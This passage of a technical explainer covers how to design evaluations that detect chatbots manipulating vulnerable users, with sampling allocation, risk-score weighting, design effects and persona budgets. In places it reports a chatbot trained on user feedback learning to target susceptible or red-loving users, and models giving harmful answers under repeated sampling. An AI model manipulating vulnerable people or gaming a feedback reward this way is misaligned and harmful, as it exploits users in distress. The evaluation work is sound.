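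The best split is very different if the tester wants to know how much worse the affected group fares than everyone else. The tester is then comparing the two groups' rates instead of adding them up, so group size no longer matters and each group's quota should be proportional to its standard deviation alone. With the same chatbot and judge, this puts 80% of the sample in the affected group, compared with 8% when the tester is estimating the overall rate.

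A noisy judge makes the conflict worse. If the background rate rises to 5%, results from ordinary users vary more, and Neyman allocation cuts the affected group's share of the sample to 3.6%. At a background rate of 0.1%, the share is about 20%. If the rate were known to be zero, there would be no reason to test ordinary users, and the formula would put every persona in the affected group. In practice, the tester needs some ordinary personas to check whether the rate is zero.

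Costs can also differ between groups. If personas in the affected group cost four times as much, perhaps because a clinician has to review them, the version of the formula for unequal costs divides the group's term by the square root of four, and the group's share of the sample falls to 3.9%. Cost is a good reason to use fewer of these personas when estimating an average, but a detection test still needs its 14 personas.

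The formula also requires each group's standard deviation, which nobody knows before the test. Estimating it from a small pilot is risky when harm is uncommon. In a pilot of ten personas per group, the affected group shows no manipulation 11% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a tester who plugs that into the formula gives the group no further personas. In replays of real data on online comments, Morikawa and colleagues found that such rules could have errors more than ten times as large as the ideal allocation's.

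Their own method chooses each observation in turn. It draws a plausible variance for each group from the range that the results so far allow, then samples the group where another observation would reduce the error most if those variances were correct. A group with few observations has a wide range, so it can still be chosen after a run of clean results. On the comment data, the method's error stayed within about 8% of the ideal and was 7% to 14% lower than with equal quotas. But the method is designed to estimate an average precisely. For detection, a tester can more simply set a minimum quota for each suspected group before the pilot, so that early clean results don't leave a group undersampled.

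### Where the group shares come from

The chatbot's own logs are the best source for the shares. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations from Anthropic's consumer chatbot Claude, drawn at random from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or take over personal decisions. They also rated the users' circumstances, including how vulnerable each user seemed.

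Rating every conversation with a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers used two stages. A small model first discarded conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. A larger model then rated these on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

The first stage loses some real cases. To measure the loss, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The small model discarded 12.07% of the conversations that the larger one rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so its recall, the share of relevant cases it kept, was about 88%. The small model kept 21.6% of these user-rated conversations but only 7.35% of ordinary traffic, so the two sets clearly differ, and its recall on ordinary traffic may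 not be exactly the same.

About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, which the researchers' scale defines by signs such as an acute crisis or imminent danger to the user's safety. Including moderate cases, such as users in acute distress or facing a major life disruption, raises the total to 31,222 conversations, or about 2.1%. Correcting for the 9% of cases that the small model discarded on this type of scale would raise the share to roughly 2.3%. A group defined by visible vulnerability would therefore be about as large as the 2% group in the running example, though this doesn't show that a chatbot manipulates these users.

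Severe "reality distortion potential" appeared in 0.076% of conversations. This rating describes what the chatbot did, such as confirming a delusion or presenting fabricated information. The figure is therefore comparable to πh, the overall rate of harmful conversations, and not to π, the size of the group at risk. At this rate, a random sample needs about 3,900 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

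About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with about 5% each for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 400 software conversations, with fewer than four such cases among them. The same number of conversations about relationships and lifestyle would include about 32. Quotas are also easier to set by topic than by vulnerability, because the tester can tell the topic from the opening message.

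Some evidence suggests that vulnerable users are the right people to oversample. Sharma and colleagues found potential for distortion more often when the user seemed more vulnerable. Users also gave conversations with that potential more thumbs-up votes than average, and in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a similar kind of reward taught a therapy chatbot to target people. But the logs can't show that Claude treated vulnerable users differently, because people in a crisis also ask different questions, which may be harder to answer well whoever asks them. A stratified test can separate the two explanations by giving vulnerable and other personas the same opening message.

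These shares are imperfect weights. The researchers counted conversations without linking those from the same user, so they couldn't calculate the share of users who are vulnerable. The larger model also matched a human rater's exact severity level only 74% of the time, on a validation set in which the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases. The shares can also go out of date. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, signs of vulnerability became considerably more common, and the researchers could not tell whether users had changed, users were disclosing more, or different people were leaving ratings.

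OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimated shares of both users and messages for ChatGPT. The table lists these estimates, along with the size of random sample that would include 14 users from each group on average.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Random users needed to include 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 20,000 |
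| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | about 9,300 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 9,300 |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, probably because people in distress also use ChatGPT for other things. The definitions for suicide also differ, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure includes only explicit ones. The categories overlap, so a tester who uses them as strata needs a rule for assigning people who belong to two.

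OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods and its users changed. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests with long simulated conversations but gave no new estimates of these shares. By September, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 shares still held, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

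Surveys are a third source, and the only one that doesn't depend on the companies. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% asked generative AI for advice about their mental health. Among those aged 18 to 21, 22.2% did. These are shares of young people, not of any chatbot's users, so a tester would need the users' age distribution to turn them into weights.

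Unless they are weighted, results from a test that oversamples at-risk users are a poor guide to ordinary use. MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's public benchmark, has 1,215 synthetic conversations. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 28.3% of them are emergencies and another 18.2% involve severe distress, and that the benchmark's mix of topics does not match their real frequency in ChatGPT. Suppose a model fails in 10% of emergencies and 1% of other conversations. Its average failure rate on the benchmark would be about 3.5%, but if emergencies were 1% of real conversations about mental health, its failure rate in use would be 1.09%. For a model that failed mostly in everyday conversations, the benchmark average would understate the real rate.

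### When the group is badly drawn

The figure of 14 assumes that every persona in the quota shows the cue to which the chatbot reacts. If only a share c of them do, a conversation contains manipulation with probability ch, and the formula for a random sample applies with c in place of π. For example, if one persona in five shows the cue, ch is 0.04 and the tester needs 74 personas. Testing only 14 would give a 44% chance of finding the problem. If no persona shows the cue, the test can't find the problem at any sample size.

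| Share of personas showing the cue (c) | Personas for a 95% chance | Chance of a case with 14 personas |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 95.6% |
| 50% | 29 | 77.1% |
| 20% | 74 | 43.5% |
| 5% | 299 | 13.1% |
| 2% | 748 | 5.5% |
| 0% | no number is enough | 0% |

The row for 2% is the same as random sampling because 2% of all users are affected. Oversampling therefore helps even when the tester's guess is poor, as long as the cue is more common in the chosen group than among users in general. It does not help if the guess is unrelated to the cue. In the experiment where the chatbot learned to target users who liked red, a quota of gullible personas would have included red-lovers only at the general rate. If none of the profiles mentioned a colour, the quota would have included no personas that could reveal the targeting.

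Fourteen clean conversations limit ch to 19%, whatever the value of c. When c is 20%, the harm rate among the people the chatbot actually targets could still be as high as 96%.

Personas can fail to show the cue because the tester chose the wrong trait or drew the group too broadly. They can also fail because the language model playing the persona writes in the same confident, articulate way for everyone, so the right trait is in the description but never comes out in the conversation. To check for the second problem, the tester can give another reader the persona's messages without the description and ask which group the persona belongs to. If the reader does no better than chance, the messages probably gave the chatbot little evidence of the group either. This check can't reveal that the tester chose the wrong trait.

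Defining an at-risk group too broadly reduces power but doesn't bias the estimate of the population rate. Suppose the tester oversamples a group that makes up 10% of users and includes everyone affected, so that one member in five is affected. The group's flag rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%, and the weighted total is 0.1 × 4.8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.38%, as before. The estimate is unbiased only if the personas are representative of the group. If the tester fills the quota with the most extreme cases, which are easier to write, but weights them as the whole 10%, the estimate will be too high whenever those cases are flagged more often than the rest of the group.

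Testing mostly extreme cases can also miss failures. In August 2026 Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes had trouble with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. A tester who simulated mostly users in obvious crisis would have had few personas that could trigger the remaining failures.

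That evaluation averages about 650 conversations per variant. If the conversations were independent, that would be enough to catch any behaviour that occurs in at least 0.5% of conversations with such users. But a test made up only of people in crisis has no comparison group, so it can't show that a model treats them worse than others.

When several traits are plausible targets, separate quotas for each are safer than one mixed group. Suppose a tester suspects five equally common types of user, and the chatbot targets one of them. Testing 14 personas of each type, 70 in total, gives a 95.6% chance of detecting the manipulation. Drawing personas at random from the five types takes 74 for about the same chance, because the number from the targeted type varies by chance. More important, separate quotas show which type the chatbot targets.

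### Drawing users by risk score

If a model can give each user or conversation a risk score, the tester can make the chance of drawing a conversation proportional to its score, which uses more information than sorting users into a few groups. The tester then weights each result by one over that chance. A conversation that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much, so the overall estimate still describes the population.

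Suppose the 2% of users in the affected group have a score of 10 and everyone else has a score of 1. In a sample of 1,000 drawn in this way, about 169 people come from the affected group. If the judge flags 20% of the affected group and 1% of everyone else, it flags about 34 of the 169 and 8 of the others, a raw rate of 4.2%. Giving each of the 169 a weight of 0.1 and everyone else a weight of 1 brings the estimate back to 1.38%, the rate across all users. A tester who is simulating users can base a persona on each person drawn from the logs and give it that person's weight.

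Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that has run daily at the image-sharing platform Pinterest for over a year. It estimates what share of the views on a given day went to content that breaks a particular rule. Each item's weight in the draw is

Cᵛ × (sᵞ + ε),

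where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small positive number. The exponents v and γ control how strongly views and risk influence the draw, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. A language model, whose errors need separate monitoring, then decides whether each sampled item breaks the rule. The risk score influences only which items get a label, never the label itself.

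Compared with sampling by views alone, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. With a similar increase, a tester looking for rare manipulation would read between a sixth and an eleventh as many conversations for each case found.

The small number ε is essential because it gives every item some chance of selection, even one with a score near zero. No weighting can correct for items that had no chance. In the first stage of the Claude study, conversations that the small model discarded had no chance of reaching the larger one, so the cases among them are missing from the results. Sending a random 1% of the discarded conversations to the larger model, with a weight of 100 each, would have fixed this and required about 13,900 extra ratings. If the small model had missed 9% of the moderately or severely vulnerable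 users, as in the validation data, the extra ratings would have found about 31 of the users it missed.

A weight of 100 can make the estimate depend heavily on one conversation. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 999 have a weight of 1 and one, with a very low score, has a weight of 100. The estimated rate is 100/1,099, or 9.1%, if the judge flags only that conversation, and zero if it flags none. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 110, so the sample of 1,000 is only about as informative as an equally weighted sample of 110. The weights of 100 in the 1% check just described are less of a problem because thousands of conversations share them and no single one dominates the estimate.

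Dobi and colleagues simulated the effect by drawing samples of 10,000 from 300,000 artificial items, about 0.5% of which broke the rule. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15% but cut the effective sample size to 8% of the actual one. At γ = 4, about 20% of the sampled items broke the rule, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 and the effective sample size was about 1% of the actual one. The researchers recommend the smallest γ that produces enough violations.

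That recommendation is right for estimating a rate. If the tester only wants to find one confirmed case, the sample at γ = 4 is the best of them, because it contains the most violations and the weights don't matter. As with Neyman allocation, a design that suits one purpose can be poor for the other, so a tester who wants to do both may do better to draw two samples.

An outdated score makes the estimate less precise but causes no systematic error, provided the tester knows the drawing probabilities. When the researchers made the simulated score much worse at separating violations from harmless items, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval became 63% wider. The effective sample size hardly changed, because it depends only on the weights. A tester therefore also has to track the share of cases in the sample, which fell from 1.9% to 0.8% in this simulation.

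Sampling can combine risk scores with fixed groups. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the data into strata with fixed quotas, then draw by risk score within each stratum. The quotas limit the damage from a bad score because it can't shift the sample from one stratum to another. On a breast-cancer data set with 50 labels, drawing by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, with a relative efficiency of 0.92. The combined method reached 1.65, which means its squared error was about 40% smaller than with random sampling.

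The combination isn't always the most efficient method. On a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, its efficiency was only 2.20, compared with 3.44 for drawing by score alone. The combination beats ordinary stratified sampling only if the score reduces the variance within the strata on average, and a score that often ranks harmful cases below harmless ones will increase that variance.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro use proportional quotas because Neyman allocation requires variances that are unknown before labelling. In the running example, proportional quotas would give the affected group only 20 of 1,000 places. To find targeted manipulation, a tester can keep the two-stage design but raise the quotas for the suspected groups, and use the score within each group to pick the people most likely to show the cue.

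## Dividing the budget among personas, conversations and repeats

A tester with a budget of 300 runs (single exchanges with the chatbot) can do one run with each of 300 personas or ten runs with each of 30. In the running example, if the tester draws the personas at random and the judge makes no mistakes, the first plan has a 70% chance of finding manipulation and the second a 42% chance. Runs with the same persona partly duplicate one another, and the best split depends on how much.

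### Three sources of variation

Scores vary because the chatbot treats some personas worse than others, because the same persona fares worse with some openings than with others, and because repeats of the same opening differ by chance. Suppose a tester draws P personas, gives each one C openings of its own and runs every opening R times. The variance of the mean score is then

σ²(persona)/P + σ²(opening)/(PC) + σ²(repeat)/(PCR).

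More repeats reduce only the last term. More openings reduce the last two, and more personas reduce all three.

Suppose the chatbot in the running example manipulates the affected group on only half of all openings, and in 40% of the runs that start from those openings. The group's average harm rate is still 20%. The persona component is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.2², or about 0.0008. An affected persona's rate is either 40% or zero, depending on the opening, which gives a variance of 0.04. Only 2% of personas are affected, so the opening component is 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.0008. The repeat component is 0.0024, three times as large. The table shows three ways to divide 300 runs of this chatbot, whose overall harm rate is 0.4%.

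| Personas | Openings per persona | Runs per opening | Standard error of overall rate | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 points | 70% |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 0.61 points | 42% |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 0.78 points | 26% |

Repeating the same conversation is the worst use of the budget, even though chance differences between repeats are the largest source of variation, because runs with new personas average out those differences too. If the tester has run out of personas, new conversation openings are the next best choice.

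The formula gains a term if every persona starts from the same few openings, because an opening that happens to provoke the chatbot then affects all personas. This term shrinks only as the number of openings grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives each such shared choice its own term. Messing used a single judge model and a single wording of its instructions on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. The usual 95% intervals worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because they kept narrowing while the error from the shared choices stayed the same.

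### The design effect

For many purposes, it is enough to separate variation between personas from all other variation. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that lies between personas, and it equals the correlation between two runs with the same persona.

Take m runs with one persona, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

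(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The mean of m independent runs would have a variance of σ²/m, so the factor in square brackets is the design effect. Therefore, m runs with one persona give as much information as m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent runs. This number is m when ρ is zero and 1 when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, it never exceeds 1/ρ, however large m is.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran every pairing of a simulated user and a chatbot three times and found an intraclass correlation of 0.75. At that value, three repeats give as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.75) = 1.2 independent runs, and even unlimited repeats give only as much as 1.33. But the study covered nine chatbots, so the 0.75 partly reflects differences between chatbots, which don't matter when testing only one.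 If those differences made up half of the variance between pairings, the correlation for a single chatbot would be 0.6, and three repeats would give as much information as about 1.4 independent runs.

In the running example, if every conversation with an affected persona carries the same independent risk, ρ is h(1 − π)/(1 − πh), or 0.197. This is almost exactly the harm rate when the affected group is small. At this correlation, ten runs with one persona are worth 3.6 independent runs. A judge who wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations lowers ρ to about 0.05. Random false alarms add variation within personas, so a low correlation can be a sign of a noisy judge.

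Kaur applies the same correction to safety benchmarks that contain many prompts written from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur also warns that putting the effective number of runs into a detection formula gives only an approximate answer. In the running example, 300 runs with 30 personas are equivalent to 108 independent runs, for which the formula gives a 35% chance of finding a case, while the correct figure is 42%.

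### The chance of finding a case

An affected persona produces at least one case in R independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − h)ᴿ. A randomly drawn persona is affected with probability π and therefore produces a case with probability π[1 − (1 − h)ᴿ]. For P personas drawn independently, the probability of at least one case is

1 − [1 − π(1 − (1 − h)ᴿ)]ᴾ.

The table uses this formula for 300 runs when 2% of users are affected.

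| Personas × runs each | h = 50% | h = 20% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 95.1% | 70.0% | 5.8% |
| 100 × 3 | 82.9% | 62.5% | 5.8% |
| 30 × 10 | 45.4% | 41.7% | 5.6% |
| 10 × 30 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 5.1% |

At a harm rate of 20%, ten runs per persona detect manipulation for 89% of affected personas, so further runs with the same persona add little. A sample of 30 personas includes nobody from the affected group 55% of the time, so no number of repeats can raise the detection rate above 45%.

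At a harm rate of 1%, a persona with nine clean runs is almost as likely to reveal something new on the tenth run as a new persona is on its first. Concentrating the runs therefore loses almost nothing, although all four plans are far too small. When R × h is well below 1, R runs with one persona lose a fraction of roughly (R − 1)h/2 compared with runs spread over new personas. For ten runs at h = 1%, the loss is 4.5%. At h = 20%, R × h is 2, so the approximation no longer holds, and the actual loss is 55%.

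Repeats are also much less wasteful when the tester already knows the affected group. If all its members have a harm rate of exactly 20%, only the total number of runs matters, so two affected personas with seven runs each have the same 95.6% chance of revealing the manipulation as 14 with one run each. In reality, some members will probably be easier to manipulate than others. Suppose their harm rates follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 18 points. Fourteen personas with one run each still have a 95.6% chance, but the chance falls to 93.8% for seven with two runs each and 84.9% for two with seven runs each.

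### Correlations that researchers have measured

Evidence on how similar repeated runs are comes mostly from tests of ability. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model's five runs all succeeded or all failed on 80% of the problems. Compared with a single run, unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

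These correlations are probably higher than a test for manipulation would find. The researchers set most of the models to a low temperature, which makes their output less random, and most problems were either clearly within a model's ability or clearly beyond it. A chatbot that manipulates an affected user in one conversation out of five is much less consistent.

Lower correlations still greatly reduce the effective sample size when there are many repeats. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was only 0.258, but with 20 answers per prompt the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

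Testers can also create repeats by accident. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) built panels of 500 synthetic survey respondents, each described by four demographic attributes. Many respondents shared all four, so a panel contained only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and a model gave nearly the same answers each time it received the same prompt. Accounting for this repetition widened the intervals by a median factor of 2.27. This is a design effect of about 5, which means the 500 synthetic respondents gave about as much information as roughly 100 independent ones.

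Duplicate personas make rare manipulation easier to miss. If each distinct description has a 2% chance of containing the cue that triggers the manipulation, 57 descriptions have a 68% chance of including it, while 500 are almost certain to. A tester should therefore count distinct descriptions before counting conversations. Changing only the names in the descriptions doesn't help if the chatbot reacts to something else.

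Messing compared three ways of dividing the same number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and used the answer key to measure the actual error of each estimate. The first plan was to ask every question three times, and the second was to ask as many questions as possible once. The third started with a pilot of 30 questions, which showed that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. Calls under this plan therefore went to new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and then to new wordings of the instructions.

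At every budget, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the pilot-based plan. The second plan did well until it had used all the questions. Its error then stopped falling, and at larger budgets the pilot-based plan had about half as much. MMLU measures an average, so the size of the gain won't carry over to a search for rare cases, but the order of allocation agrees with the variance formula.

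Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked whether a tester can predict how much more a score will vary when the problems come from fewer sources. A model's score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems when they came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. In the main test, using fewer sources multiplied the standard deviation by 3.52, close to the factor of 3.49 predicted from a pilot on 15 other source questions.

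The simple design effect predicted only 2.77 because its formula ignores how much of the template pool a test uses. The widely spread test had used almost half of a small pool, which made it more precise than a draw of the same size from an unlimited supply. The correction for this also applies when a tester draws 100 personas from a library of 200 and wants the average for that library, but not when the library represents millions of users.

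### Error bars when personas have several runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the social scientists' usual remedy, clustered standard errors, to tests of language models. For n runs with scores s and overall mean s̄, the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over personas of (Σ over that persona's runs of (s − s̄))²].

The tester adds up the deviations within each persona before squaring them. If a persona's runs all fall on the same side of the mean, their deviations add up and increase the standard error, whereas deviations that vary independently largely cancel. When every persona has the same number of runs, the tester can get practically the same result by averaging each persona's scores and treating the averages as the data.

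Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three public tests with related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a maths test with the same questions in several languages and 1.10 on another reading test.

The method needs a reasonable number of personas. In Qiu's study, intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, instead of the intended 95%. When all the tasks in another test came from one software project, such intervals never contained the target, because one project provides no information about differences between projects. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from other data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This worked well for average scores but not for the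 share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%. The share of users manipulated at least once is the same kind of measure, so its intervals need a separate check.

Miller also recommends comparing two models on the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. In the running example, testing both chatbots on the same personas doesn't help if the comparison chatbot is harmless and a random 1% of its conversations is falsely flagged. Its flag rate is then the same for every persona, so there are no shared differences to cancel. Using the same personas would help if both chatbots tended to be flagged with the same ones.

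Some testers lower the temperature to make repeats agree. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. If a chatbot gives a sound answer 80% of the time and a manipulative one 20% of the time, a setting that always selects the more likely answer would hide the manipulation.

The right error bar also depends on whether the claim is about the personas in the test or about users in general. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the US standards institute's publication AI 800-3 from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems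 in the test.

Published uncertainty intervals often reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. This is true of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents with 89 tasks, where the published intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing reanalysed the results and also allowed for differences between tasks and between the software setups that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

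Repeats are the right choice when the claim is narrow. If a developer has found 30 personas whom a chatbot manipulates, they can test whether an update has stopped the manipulation by running those 30 again many times. The result gives little evidence about people whom the updated chatbot might target instead.

### When thousands of repeats make sense

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also shows how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. For the 313 harmful requests described earlier, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

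| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This is consistent with the advice to prefer new personas. The researchers already had the inputs they cared about, so they didn't have to search for an affected group. For many requests, the chance of a harmful answer was also tiny. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, and the early samples are rarely redundant.

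To avoid so many runs, the researchers used importance sampling. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model is to give it. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside tester of a commercial chatbot usually can't use it.

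The same study also shows the risk of repeating one opening. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models. Some rewrites changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case raising the estimate from 0.02% to 45%. A thousand repeats of that request's original wording would have had only an 18% chance of producing any harmful answer, while a few runs of the rewritten version would probably have produced one.

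### Surveys for animal disease

Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when they want to show that a country is free of a disease. Infection tends to cluster in a few herds, so inspectors first select herds and then test several animals in each. They set a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection the survey must be able to detect, for both the share of infected herds and the share of infected animals within an infected herd. If we treat herds as personas and animals as runs, the two design prevalences correspond to π and h, and the detection formula is the same.

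*Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* plans for infection in 5% of herds and in 30% of the animals in each infected herd. A 95% chance of detection takes 558 animals, nine from each of 62 herds. Testing only one animal per herd would take 199 animals from 199 herds. Inspectors accept the extra blood tests because visiting another farm costs much more than testing another cow on the same farm.

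*Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, a plan for testing deer and related animals, samples 30 animals from each of up to 100 areas. This gives about a 95% chance of finding the disease if it is present in 3% of areas and affects 10% of the animals there. If every animal could come from a different, randomly chosen area, about 1,000 animals would be enough instead of 3,000.

For chatbot testers, the costs are usually reversed. A language model can write another persona for less than the price of a long conversation, so the surveys' reason for repeating measurements doesn't justify 30 runs per persona. The surveys are a better model when a new persona is expensive, for example because a clinician has to write it.

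A tester needs spare personas to replace those whose model refuses the role or stops playing it halfway through. Disease surveys allow for similar losses. According to *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae*, investigators in Sweden calculated that they needed 315 sheep herds to detect *Salmonella* infection in 1% of herds. They raised the number to 474 because they expected many farmers not to respond.

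### From a pilot to a plan

A pilot can estimate how much results vary across personas, openings and repeats, but it has to focus on the groups the tester suspects, because 15 randomly drawn users would include nobody from a 2% group 74% of the time. In Qiu's maths test, predictions were off by −38% to +20% when based on six source questions, and by −11% to +16% when based on 15. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem, because testers can't tell chance variation from lasting differences with a single run. A reasonable pilot for one suspected group might therefore have 15 personas, four openings for each and three repeats of every opening, or 180 runs.

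The tester can estimate the components in order:

1. The repeat component is the average variance among repeats of the same opening.
2. The opening component is the average variance among one persona's opening means, minus the repeat component divided by R.
3. The persona component is the variance among the persona means, minus the opening component divided by C and the repeat component divided by CR.

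A negative estimate counts as zero. The mixed models that NIST recommends estimate such components in one step and can handle yes-or-no labels, but they need more assumptions. They also show where repeats would help. A set of language models averaged about 83% on both a table task and a logical-argument task, but their answers to a given question were less consistent on the logic task, so repeats would be more useful there.

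If the pilot contains few flagged conversations, all these estimates will be poor, and the tester should try several plausible correlations instead of relying on one. The pilot also can't provide π, which has to come from usage logs or from a decision about how small a group the test must be able to detect.

With these inputs, the tester can simulate the whole test. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each persona's harm rate from a beta distribution and then draws its number of harmful runs from a binomial distribution with that rate. For a mean rate μ and an intraclass correlation ρ, the beta distribution's parameters are μ(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1).

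For targeted manipulation, the beta distribution should describe only the affected group. If the tester fits it to all users in the running example, with a mean of 0.4% and a correlation of 0.197, the model predicts a 48% chance of success for the plan with 30 personas and ten runs each. The true chance cannot exceed 45%, which is the chance that such a sample includes an affected persona. The model overestimates success because it assigns every user at least a slight chance of being manipulated.

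A better simulation first gives each persona a 2% chance of being affected. It then draws a harm rate for each affected persona, here from a beta distribution with parameters 0.8 and 3.2, which has a mean of 20% and implies a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same affected persona. Next, it generates the runs, adds the judge's false alarms and applies the rule for failing the chatbot. The power is the share of simulated tests that the chatbot fails. Running the same simulation with nobody affected gives the false-alarm rate. Ten thousand simulated tests estimate either figure to within about one percentage point.

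If there are no false alarms and a single case is enough to fail the chatbot, the power is 70% for 300 personas with one run each, 57% for 100 personas with three runs each, and 34% for 30 personas with ten runs each. The last two figures were 62.5% and 42% when all affected users had the same harm rate, so concentrating the runs on fewer personas loses even more power when harm rates differ within the affected group.

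The last input is how much of the budget a new persona uses compared with a run. The table again assumes a constant harm rate of 20% and shows the budget, measured in runs, needed for a 95% chance of at least one case.

| Runs per persona | Personas needed | Cost if personas are free | Cost if a persona costs 5 runs | Cost if a persona costs 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 748 | 748 | 4,488 | 15,708 |
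| 2 | 415 | 830 | 2,905 | 9,130 |
| 3 | 306 | 918 | 2,448 | 7,038 |
| 5 | 222 | 1,110 | 2,220 | 5,550 |
| 10 | 167 | 1,670 | 2,505 | 5,010 |

If personas are free, the cheapest plan is to run each one once. If a persona costs as much as five runs, the cheapest plan is five runs per persona, and if it costs as much as 20 runs, the cheapest plan is nine. Ausvet, a veterinary epidemiology firm, offers an online calculator that solves the same problem for herds and animals.

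Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per persona that estimates the average most precisely under such costs. It multiplies the ratio of within-persona to between-persona variance by the ratio of the cost of a persona to the cost of a run, then takes the square root. In the running example it gives 4.5 and 9.0 runs, so here, unusually, a plan that is good for estimating an average is also good for detection. In either case, the tester should use a new opening for each run with the same persona.

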